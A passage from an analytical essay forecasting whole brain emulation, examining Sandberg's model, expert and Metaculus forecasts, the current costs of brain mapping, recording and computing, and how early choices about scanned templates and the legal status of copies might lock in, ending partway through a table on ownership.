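The exponential model puts no ceiling on computing power, yet it predicts emulation half a century later than the S-curve does. This is because a plain exponential follows the average rate of progress over many decades, whereas an S-curve can follow the faster progress after 2000.

Sandberg wrote that other data and other curves don't change his conclusions drastically. That holds for the conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, which happens in all three versions. But the date and the order in which the technologies arrive do change drastically. In the model, the order depends on the price of computing, the level of detail and the time modelling takes, so the model can't predict it unless those are known.

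Better data on computer prices would help forecast hardware, but Sandberg thought that how long modelling would take probably couldn't be estimated at all. Forecasters can compare scanning with earlier projects that scaled up a measuring technique, but nobody yet knows which past projects modelling resembles. It might be a long job of measuring thousands of cell types, which more money would speed up, or it might depend on a mechanism no one has thought of. Researchers will find out which by solving much of the problem, and Sandberg pointed out that this will be too late to help the forecast. He suggested that breaking the problem into smaller parts might remove some of the uncertainty.

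The model may also leave out technologies that emulation turns out to require. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the required technologies, and that the rest may include slow ones that delay emulation. Adding a requirement can never bring the arrival date forward. If a neglected technology has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2064, independently of the others, a 50 per cent chance of emulation by then falls to 40 per cent.

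### Spare computers and energy

Sandberg measured the overhang, which he called overshoot, as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware can run when emulation arrives. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price could begin to compete with human workers. If hardware comes last, the number lies between 0.001 and 1, because the project has spent its whole budget of up to $1 billion on one emulation.

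If scanning or modelling comes last, $1 million could run far more emulations. The most typical half of Sandberg's results stay below 1,000, but the top quarter start at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person now alive.

The largest figures reflect the curve fitting more than they reflect what computers could do. One in twenty of the curves fitted to Koh and Magee's data implies that by 2100 a dollar will buy more than 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of matter, all computing at that limit. Sandberg himself doubted these extreme cases. Smaller overhangs, like the one in the worked example, require only a modelling delay of ten or twenty years while prices keep falling.

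He also used the historical improvement in computations per joule to project how much energy the first emulations would use. In most histories an emulation needs much more power than the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production.

Physics sets a minimum here too, because erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10³³ operations a second, roughly what he thought a simulation of the brain's proteins would take. If each operation erased just one bit, a computer running at that speed would use about three terawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. Cooling it to 3 kelvin would lower the minimum only a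 hundredfold, and the refrigeration would use energy too. An emulation at that level of detail would therefore be far too expensive to run unless engineers avoided the limit with reversible computing, which doesn't erase information.

The model doesn't include the price of energy, and it samples energy efficiency separately from computing power. A project in one of its simulated histories can therefore buy a computer that it couldn't afford to run, which makes some of the hardware dates too early.

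### A good trend and a bad date

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict from hardware alone when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive. He estimated how much computing the retina does, because scientists understood it better than any other part of the nervous system, and scaled the figure up to get 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed, and human-level AI would arrive, by about 2010. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

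If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by less than seven years, so Moravec's forecast must have seemed robust. But this checks only the quantities on his graph. The date also depended on how much researchers understood about intelligence, and on how much computing power a machine would need given that understanding. Moravec had a reliable trend for hardware but not for either of these.

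Sandberg's model is better in this respect because it includes a separate date for modelling. In the worked example, a forecaster who looked only at hardware would have expected emulation in 2047, 16 years too early. But the modelling date comes from a guess with a standard deviation of 30 years. Including it helps a forecaster avoid Moravec's overconfidence, but doesn't help much in predicting when the models will work.

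### How the 2014 assumptions have fared

Sandberg left memory out of the model because he expected storage to be sufficient many years before processing power was, but memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than processing power. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed, mainly because the processors were waiting for messages from one another. A revised model would need separate dates for memory and communication, and hardware would then come last more often.

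On the other hand, enough hardware for a moderately detailed emulation may be close. Zanichelli and colleagues think a cluster approaching the size of xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI data centres, could run one if data can move between the chips fast enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that this would require 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At an assumed $30,000 each, these would cost between $300 million and $1.2 billion, around the top of Sandberg's budget range. A project with that budget might be able to buy the computer before anyone can supply a scan or a working model to run on it. A project with $1 million would have to wait for prices to halve about ten times.

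All this assumes that a moderately detailed model is good enough, and neuroscientists haven't settled whether it is. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require recording the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Sandberg's spread of about one level either way looks narrow given how unsettled the question is, although having to record molecules doesn't necessarily mean having to simulate them.

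Sandberg's assumptions about when research would start are harder to check, because it isn't clear what counts as a start. He meant a shift from small exploratory scans to industrial scanning of whole brains. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that, according to Schons, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If that was the start, Sandberg's figures imply nearly an even chance of a complete human scan by 2033, which is very hard to believe.

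If the shift hasn't happened yet, the remaining possible start dates run from 2026 to 2044. Their average is 2035, compared with 2029 in 2014, so scanning and modelling should both come about six years later than the original model implied. Sandberg also put no limit on what a project could spend on scanning, though he noted that the model ought to have one. Both points suggest scanning is more likely to come last than his figures of 8 or 17 per cent imply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* leaves open whether scanning or modelling is the bottleneck, because nobody knows how many measurements of living neurons the modellers will need.

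### What other forecasters expect

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They added a fourth requirement, a simulated body and environment, to scanning, modelling and hardware. They thought the greatest uncertainties were whether engineers could develop tiny probes to record activity inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They combined these two uncertainties into four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

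Their date of 2063 is almost the same as Sandberg's median but doesn't confirm it, because they picked a year 50 years away and asked what might have happened by then. Their emphasis on probes is more informative, since it suggests they expected a shortage of recordings from living brains to be a major obstacle. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) returned to the importance of such probes.

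The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed in 2024 expected a much longer wait. The table gives their median estimates of when someone would first emulate a member of each species.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's respondents gave human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075, whereas Sandberg's main version puts it at 60 per cent by 2080, even with the failed histories included. The survey has its own weaknesses. Only 7 per cent of the general neuroscientists and 12 per cent of the memory specialists the team reached responded. The form offered no year between 2095 and 2125 or between 2125 and 2150, so the median date for human emulation is only accurate to within a decade or two.

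Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, is much more optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, which could take it to the end of the century.

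Schons and the neuroscientists disagree partly because they define emulation differently. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't have any particular person's memories or personality. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour no one could tell apart from the original brain's. By that standard, which is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's, Schons's first human emulation wouldn't count. They also disagree about small brains, where evidence should come sooner. A validated fly emulation by 2034 would support Schons's forecast, while continued failure to emulate a worm with 302 neurons would support the survey's.

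Other groups fall between these two or give no date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Their combined estimate was November 2073, and Metaculus displayed a range of 2042 to 2207 around it. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought emulation would probably come in the distant future, if at all, partly because projects such as the Human Brain Project had fallen short of their goals.

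People who work on preserving brains are more hopeful that emulation will come eventually. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them how likely it was that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, and the average answer was 62 per cent. The neuroscientists' median was 40 per cent for a less demanding possibility, that an emulation could in theory be made from an ideally preserved brain. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be more optimistic about it than other scientists.

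None of these groups was asked which technology would come last, but the answers to another Metaculus question offer a hint. For *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, 41 forecasters gave a median estimate of $5,306 for the cost of an hour of the emulation's experience. That is about a hundred times the hourly pay of a lawyer who earns $100,000 a year. If the hardware runs continuously for five years and accounts for the whole cost, the machine costs about $230 million, and $1 million would buy enough hardware to run 0.004 of an emulation. Even the bottom of the displayed range, about $90 an hour, implies a machine costing $4 million.

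These forecasters therefore seem to expect hardware to come last, or to be ready only shortly before the other technologies. Schons thinks the main obstacle is data. If he is right and the data take decades to collect, computers will probably be much cheaper by then, and running the first emulation for an hour should cost far less than $5,306.

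## What brain mapping, modelling and computing cost now

Mapping a neuron costs far less than it did in the 1980s, and computers large enough to run a simple model of the human brain already exist. Recording how living neurons behave has improved more slowly, and in people it may never be possible for more than a tiny part of the brain. These trends are fairly good evidence that computing hardware won't be the last requirement to be met, but weaker evidence about whether scanning or modelling will be.

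### The price of a wiring map

Researchers spent 15 years on the first complete connectome, the roundworm's, because they had to trace each neuron through printed images with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues put its cost at about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. The table shows what each price would mean for larger brains.

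| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 (recent zebrafish work) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

These totals are rough, since mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Most of the cost is proofreading, in which people correct the tracing software where it has split one neuron or joined two. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. Even if the software averaged only one error per 100,000 images when tracing a fibre, about 39 per cent of such fibres would contain at least one mistake. Correcting the local branches of a single neuron from the mouse cortex takes a person about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour.

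In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Schons, who describes the estimate, says it made brain emulation seem absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse connectome would take about five years and $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. To reach that figure, researchers would soon have to achieve roughly the price per neuron projected for 2030, which is a seventieth of what the zebrafish work cost per neuron.

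He attributes the change to three advances, the first of which is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, then add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the molecules apart evenly. A light microscope can't distinguish points much less than 250 nanometres apart, but if the tissue swells 16-fold, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart. In 2025 a team used this method to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 370 years with one microscope, or five years with 75. The method also preserves proteins, so researchers can label some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses.

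The second advance is protein barcoding, which the research non-profit E11 Bio has developed for brain mapping. Viruses carry genes into a living brain, where each neuron makes its own combination, or barcode, of up to 18 marker proteins. Each marker can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. Software can then recognise that two pieces belong to the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. Zanichelli and colleagues report that barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a test on mouse tissue. But the test covered about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

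Barcoding relies on proteins that only living cells can make, so it won't work on a brain that is already preserved. The cryonics patients whom Hanson suggested as early uploads would need another method, and a living volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan.

Automated proofreading accounts for most of the fall in the estimate. PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research, generates many possible ways of joining the pieces of a neuron, and a second model judges which resulting shapes are plausible. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, and Schons gives the new speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, and proofreaders earn $10 an hour, checking a mouse brain would cost about $75 million. At the old speed it would cost about $6 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range.

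All three advances have worked on small pieces of tissue, but $100 million for a whole mouse brain is still a projection. PATHFINDER's result comes from high-quality electron microscope images, whereas the cheap imaging uses light. E11 Bio's test used tissue expanded only fivefold. Nobody has combined these methods across a whole brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the total, and people have proofread only about 2 per cent of its neurons.

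A human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Scanning one in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. A human scan is therefore a project for governments or very large companies, even if the price per neuron falls as fast as optimists expect.

### Storing the scan

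At a resolution of 10 nanometres, with two bytes per point, an uncompressed scan of a mouse brain takes up about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and a scan of a human brain takes up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one human scan would fill at least an eighth of it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online version of the survey (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives half these amounts for both brains, presumably because its figures are based on one byte per point.

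Storage probably won't prevent a scan of a whole human brain. Existing software can compress electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing of neurons, which would reduce the scan to about 16–22 exabytes. Several large data centres could together hold that much. Recording the scan in a year would mean handling about 5 terabits a second after compression, and the particle detectors at CERN already produce raw data at well over a thousand times that rate.

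The finished emulation would be far smaller than the scan, because the program needs only a few numbers for each connection and can discard the images. The online version estimates 1–3 petabytes of memory, about a millionth of the size of the uncompressed scan. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer a one-petabyte emulation to another city in about a day.

### Why wiring alone doesn't determine behaviour

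Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and C's response is

r = w_A × a + w_B × b

where a and b are the firing rates of A and B, and w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections to C. A positive strength means that the connection excites C, and a negative one means that it inhibits C. A connectome shows that both connections exist and how large they are, but it doesn't directly give their strengths. If A and B fire equally, C responds strongly when the strengths are 3 and 1, and not at all when they are 3 and −3.

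Recordings from the living brain help to estimate connection strengths, but they may not be enough to determine them. If neurons A and B always fire together (a = b), then r = (w_A + w_B) × a. The response depends only on the sum of the two strengths, so 3 and 1 give exactly the same recording as 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to make A fire without B. Optogenetics, which uses genetic modification to make chosen neurons respond to light, allows this in animals. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that accurate emulations will depend on such interventions, because many different sets of values can fit the same passive recordings.

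A wiring map reduces the number of neuron pairs that experimenters have to measure. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about one in 10,000 is connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on one another, about 2 million pairs remain to be measured.

That assumption is doubtful in the worm. Researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time, recorded the others and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release peptides that act on cells they don't touch. No worm simulation yet includes those peptides.

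The shortage of recordings is much worse in larger brains. In mice, the widest recording covers about a million neurons, measured twice a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is fast enough to catch most spikes, would produce 7,000 times as much data per second. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that data acquisition has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate the gap would take 55 years to close. The full survey finds that recording has improved roughly a hundredfold since 2008, which would close the gap in 33 years. It will probably take longer than either estimate, because brain tissue scatters light and current microscopes can't resolve single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres.

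During an operation, surgeons can insert a fine probe into a patient's brain and record about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at the level of single neurons will never be possible. Human emulation would therefore depend on their plan to infer function from structure. One encouraging result is that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

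### What the worm, fly and mouse have shown

The worm is the best evidence that neither wiring nor computing power is enough for emulation. Its wiring has been public since 1986, researchers now have about ten connectomes from different individuals, and a home computer can run a model of its 300 neurons, yet nobody has emulated it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm, which includes 136 of the neurons and a simulated body, reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl towards food. Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The team estimated that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

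Other animals may be easier to emulate than this failure suggests. For most of those decades, nobody had the tools to record or control many of a moving worm's neurons at once. The worm also relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its wiring, and most of its neurons don't produce the all-or-nothing spikes that carry signals in larger brains.

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. The FlyWire connectome, published in 2024, maps about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron, whereas tracing a fly neuron by hand had taken 11 hours a few years earlier. Shiu and colleagues built a model on this connectome and adjusted only one number, the effect per synapse. They set it so that a strong sugar signal would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then tested 164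 of the model's predictions by experiment, and 91 per cent were correct.

That score is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied behaviours in which signals run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles. The model's neurons also do not fire until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with normal background activity.

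A different project suggests that modellers can sometimes manage with fewer recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the wiring of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model's neurons came to respond to the same things as their counterparts in real flies. This worked because the researchers knew what that part of the brain is for. It is harder to see what task they could use to train a model of the parts that store a fly's memories, let alone a person's.

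The virtual fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026 went further by connecting Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated body. In such a system, events in the virtual world stimulate the model's sensory neurons, and its output neurons move the body, which changes what the fly senses next. This is an advance on testing the brain model alone, but a convincing walk isn't good evidence that the model is accurate. The model leaves out the nerve cord, whose roughly 33,000 neurons help to coordinate the legs, so something else has to turn the brain's commands into steps. Other researchers had already made a simulated fly walk and fly realistically using trained artificial networks and no connectome.

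Eon's claim to have emulated a complete fly brain looks premature by the standards neuroscientists set out in the 2025 survey. The survey's minimum for an emulation includes a variety of cell types, but the model by Shiu and colleagues gives every neuron the same electrical properties. The survey also recommends testing models on brain activity that wasn't used to build them and on their responses when experimenters switch neurons on or off. The survey isn't independent of Eon, however, because Shiu co-wrote it and owns shares in the company.

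The main achievement in mammals is MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched films, then mapped the cubic millimetre of tissue that contained them. The map has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Because the activity and wiring come from the same animal, researchers can test whether wiring predicts activity, which human emulation will depend on. Another group trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice and used it to predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. That network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learned the neurons' outputs without copying their wiring.

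### What it costs to run a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. The yardstick here is a hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre full of chips like Nvidia's H100. That is about the size of the largest data centres AI companies are now opening. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The last column assumes that energy efficiency doubles every two years.

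| Level and what the model tracks | Operations a second | Power needed now | Wait until one gigawatt is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 kilowatts | None |
| 4: firing of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1.4 megawatts | None |
| 5: electrical state of the membrane | 10²² | 14 gigawatts | 8 years |
| 6: neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ | 14 terawatts | 28 years |
| 7: proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 140 terawatts | 34 years |
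| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 1,400 terawatts | 41 years |
| 9: arrangement of those complexes | 10³⁰ | 1.4 million terawatts | Needs reversible computing |

Level 6 would already use about four times the world's electricity. The figures are also best cases, because no brain model keeps every chip working at full speed.

For simple models, memory determines the size of the machine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron, modelled as a single point or as up to five connected compartments, needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3–4 million operations a second. If human neurons need the same, the 86 billion in a human brain would require up to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 340 H100s could perform at full speed. But they would also require 1.3–2.6 petabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 16,000 to 32,000 chips.

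The online version gives a much higher computing requirement for a human brain, about 10¹⁹ operations a second. That would take 10,000 chips, which is still fewer than the memory requires. Because memory determines the number of chips, the two versions imply computers of similar size, even though their computing requirements differ by a factor of at least 30.

Buying 16,000 to 32,000 chips would cost $480–960 million, assuming $30,000 each. If the chips last five years and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, one emulation would cost $110–225 million a year, or about $13,000–25,000 an hour. The hourly cost is two to five times what Metaculus forecasters expected for the first emulation.

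The cost is far higher if the emulation needs as much computing power as the roadmap estimates for level 5. It would take 10 million chips, costing $300 billion. Including electricity, the emulation would cost about $70 billion a year, or $8 million an hour. Much of the difference is due to how many compartments each neuron needs. Some researchers think two to five are usually enough, but detailed models can have thousands.

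Both examples assume that the emulation runs as fast as a real brain, but the human-scale models built so far have been much slower. A model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. The 2024 model at Fudan University ran up to 120 times slower than real time, and at that speed an hour of the cheaper emulation's experience would cost $1.5–3 million. The Fudan team also had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses a real one has.

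### How AI affects which technology comes last

AI companies are paying for most of the improvement in the hardware that emulation needs, including larger memories and faster links between chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips could hold the simple human model. A project could also rent chips instead of buying them. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 16,000 to 32,000 H100s for 1,000 hours would cost $40–80 million.

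Neuroscience has no comparable source of money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with the fivefold growth in data acquisition reported in the summary. Unless that changes, the longer the data takes to collect, the more spare computing power there will be when a model first works.

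AI could also make hardware harder to get. Emulation has to compete with other uses for chips, and if AI companies can earn more from the chips, the rent will rise. AI chips are also designed for large blocks of regular arithmetic, while a brain model sends vast numbers of small, irregular messages. For both reasons, the growth of AI computing probably helps emulation less than one would expect from the raw figures, though it still helps.

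AI is speeding up scanning too, as PATHFINDER shows. It may help modelling less at first, because a learning system could discover how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour only if experimenters have measured both in enough neurons.

The claim in the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that data are the main barrier deserves some suspicion, because it comes from people who want funders to pay for more data. The worm is good independent evidence for the claim, however, because its model runs on a home computer, so computing power can't be what has held it back. The Allen Institute, a research organisation where one of the survey's authors works, similarly wrote in May 2026 that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do.

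But "data" covers both wiring maps and recordings of activity, so the claim doesn't settle whether scanning or modelling will come last. If rules learned in flies and mice also predict how human neurons behave, the models could be ready before anyone can afford to scan a human brain. If they don't, a working model could come decades after the first complete human scan. The second case looks somewhat more likely at present, because more money would buy more microscopes but might not lead to the discoveries that modelling needs.

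A need for molecular detail could overturn this. A model that had to calculate the chemistry at level 6 would need about 14,000 times the computing power of a one-gigawatt data centre, and hardware could easily be the last requirement to be met. Scanning would also become harder, because a scanner would have to record far more than the 20 or so proteins that researchers can now label in one piece of tissue. The effect would be much smaller if modellers could measure the molecules once, use the measurements to set each neuron's properties and then run a simpler model.

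The cheapest way to find out whether cell-level models are enough is probably to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which the summary estimates would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If researchers had nearly complete wiring and recordings from a fly, and their best cell-level model failed to predict the fly's behaviour, the case for modelling molecules would be much stronger. If the model succeeded, the computers for a human version would already be within reach, and the remaining work would mostly be scanning and showing that the same rules hold in mammals.

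## Do early choices last? First people scanned, ownership and law

Whoever runs the first emulations will have to decide whom to copy, who owns the copies and how to keep them loyal. Those decisions could shape society for generations, or rivals could make them irrelevant within a year. Economists who studied the same problem in markets for machines and technical standards found that a small head start can become permanent if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

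### How a small lead becomes permanent

Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw one at random, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. If the first two draws are both red, the urn holds three red balls and one blue, so red's share is three quarters. The next draw will change that share, but on average it comes out the same:

(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4

This is true of every later draw too, so the expected final share of red is also three quarters, up from one half before anyone drew a ball.

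Red's share always settles, but nobody can say in advance where. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Even if the first two draws are red, blue has a one in eight chance of ending up in the majority. Early draws matter far more than later ones. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another ball moves red's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

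W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) found similar behaviour in markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose employers can hire copies of two templates, Ana and Ben. Half the employers think Ana's work is worth 10 points more than Ben's, and the other half think the reverse. Each copy already at work makes its template worth another 0.1 points to every employer, because colleagues get used to working with it. Once Ana is more than 100 copies ahead, even the employers who prefer Ben's work will hire only copies of Ana from then on.

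If employers arrive in random order, one template will build up such a lead, on average after about 10,000 orders. Knowing all the employers' tastes wouldn't help an economist predict which one. The winner may also be the worse choice overall, even though every employer chose sensibly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be able to reverse the result. When Ana is 1,000 copies ahead, a government would have to offer a subsidy worth more than 90 points to win back the employers who like Ben best.

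An early lead can also fade. If, one time in ten, whoever adds a ball to the urn ignores the draw and picks a colour by tossing a coin, red's share eventually returns to one half, whatever happened at the start. It returns slowly, though. The expected gap between red's share and one half halves only when the number of balls has grown about a thousandfold. If half of the additions ignore the draw, the gap halves each time the number of balls quadruples. So how long an early advantage lasts depends on how much of the later growth builds on what is already there.

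### The keyboard and its critics

The standard historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that its designers arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop typewriters' type bars from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Improved typewriters later solved the jamming problem, but the layout stayed. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would soon pay for itself. IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur wrote his 1983 paper, also describes QWERTY as inefficient, and says that the VHS video format beat the technologically better Beta.

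The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in 1990. They argued that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak himself had probably taken part in them. A government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. They also defended VHS, because its early tapes could hold a whole film, unlike Beta's.

In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished harmless from harmful lock-in. Some early choices last but do no damage, such as which side of the road people drive on. Others turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Lock-in is a real failure only if people could have known that an alternative was better and could have switched for less than the switch was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that this happens often, because anyone who could organise the switch would make money from it.

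If Ana and Ben are equally good workers, it hardly matters to anyone else which of them fills the offices, but a law that lets owners torture copies would matter a great deal. The argument about profit also applies much less strongly to such a law, because copies that own nothing can't pay anyone to organise a change.

### Will the first people scanned dominate?

In his 2012 talk, Hanson suggested that most emulations might come from "maybe 300 humans". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, gives the book's range as a few hundred to a thousand, each with billions or even trillions of copies. Hanson compares workers to products, most of which have only a few suppliers. He also expects wealth to become more concentrated, because emulations needn't die and leave their fortunes to less talented children. He estimates that the richest would own about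 3 per cent of everything, compared with 0.02 per cent for the richest person at the time of the talk.

The number of templates matters as well as who they are, because even a fair contest with few winners leaves a lot to chance. If half of all suitable candidates would support a law limiting copying, support among 300 templates picked at random would nearly always be within 6 percentage points of half. Among ten, it could easily be 30 points higher or lower. If each template's copies voted as a block, whether the law passed could depend on which ten were picked.

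Early templates could keep their lead because training is expensive and copying is cheap. If training a specialist costs $1 million and running a copy costs $20,000 a year, an established family of copies that has already paid for its training can cut its price to the running cost when a rival appears. A newcomer who does 1 per cent more work on the same hardware can then charge only about $200 a year more per copy. If her copies took every job, she would recover her $1 million in about 18 days in a trade with 100,000 workers, but it would take a century in a speciality with 50. Early families should therefore be easy to displace from large trades, as with the cost of scanning, but hard to displace from small ones.

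Cheaper scanning lets more newcomers compete, and changes in the work improve their chances. *The Age of Em* expects most emulations to be near a peak productive age of 50 or more subjective years, and Hanson warned in 1994 that very old minds might stop learning. When a trade changes so much that its veterans can't adapt, an established family of copies has to retrain a younger saved copy, which costs about as much as training a newcomer. At 1,000 times human speed, either can complete twenty years of training in about a week.

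Hanson also described "open source" people, who would let anyone copy them and would do almost any job for whoever paid for their hardware. Such workers would limit what others could charge. If one does 90 per cent as much work as the leading specialist on the same hardware, which costs $20,000 a year to run, the specialist can charge at most about $2,200 a year above that cost before employers switch. But a free mind could become a standard that everyone learns to work with, as free operating systems did among programmers. Open licensing would therefore reduce the income of the early families, but it might make a single early template even more common.

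### Property, debtors or persons

A new copy might belong to whoever made it, be a free worker who owes money for its hardware, or be a person who starts with everything it needs. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold under any of these arrangements. He told Gizmodo that supply and demand determine the price of labour but not who owns the labourer. He added that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages tempted slavers in the past.

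| Status of the copy | Who gets any pay above the running cost | Who can end the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The owner | The owner |
| Debtor | The lender until the copy has repaid the loan, then the copy | In effect the lender, if the copy can't pay |
| Person who owns the hardware | The copy | The copy, as long as it can pay for power |

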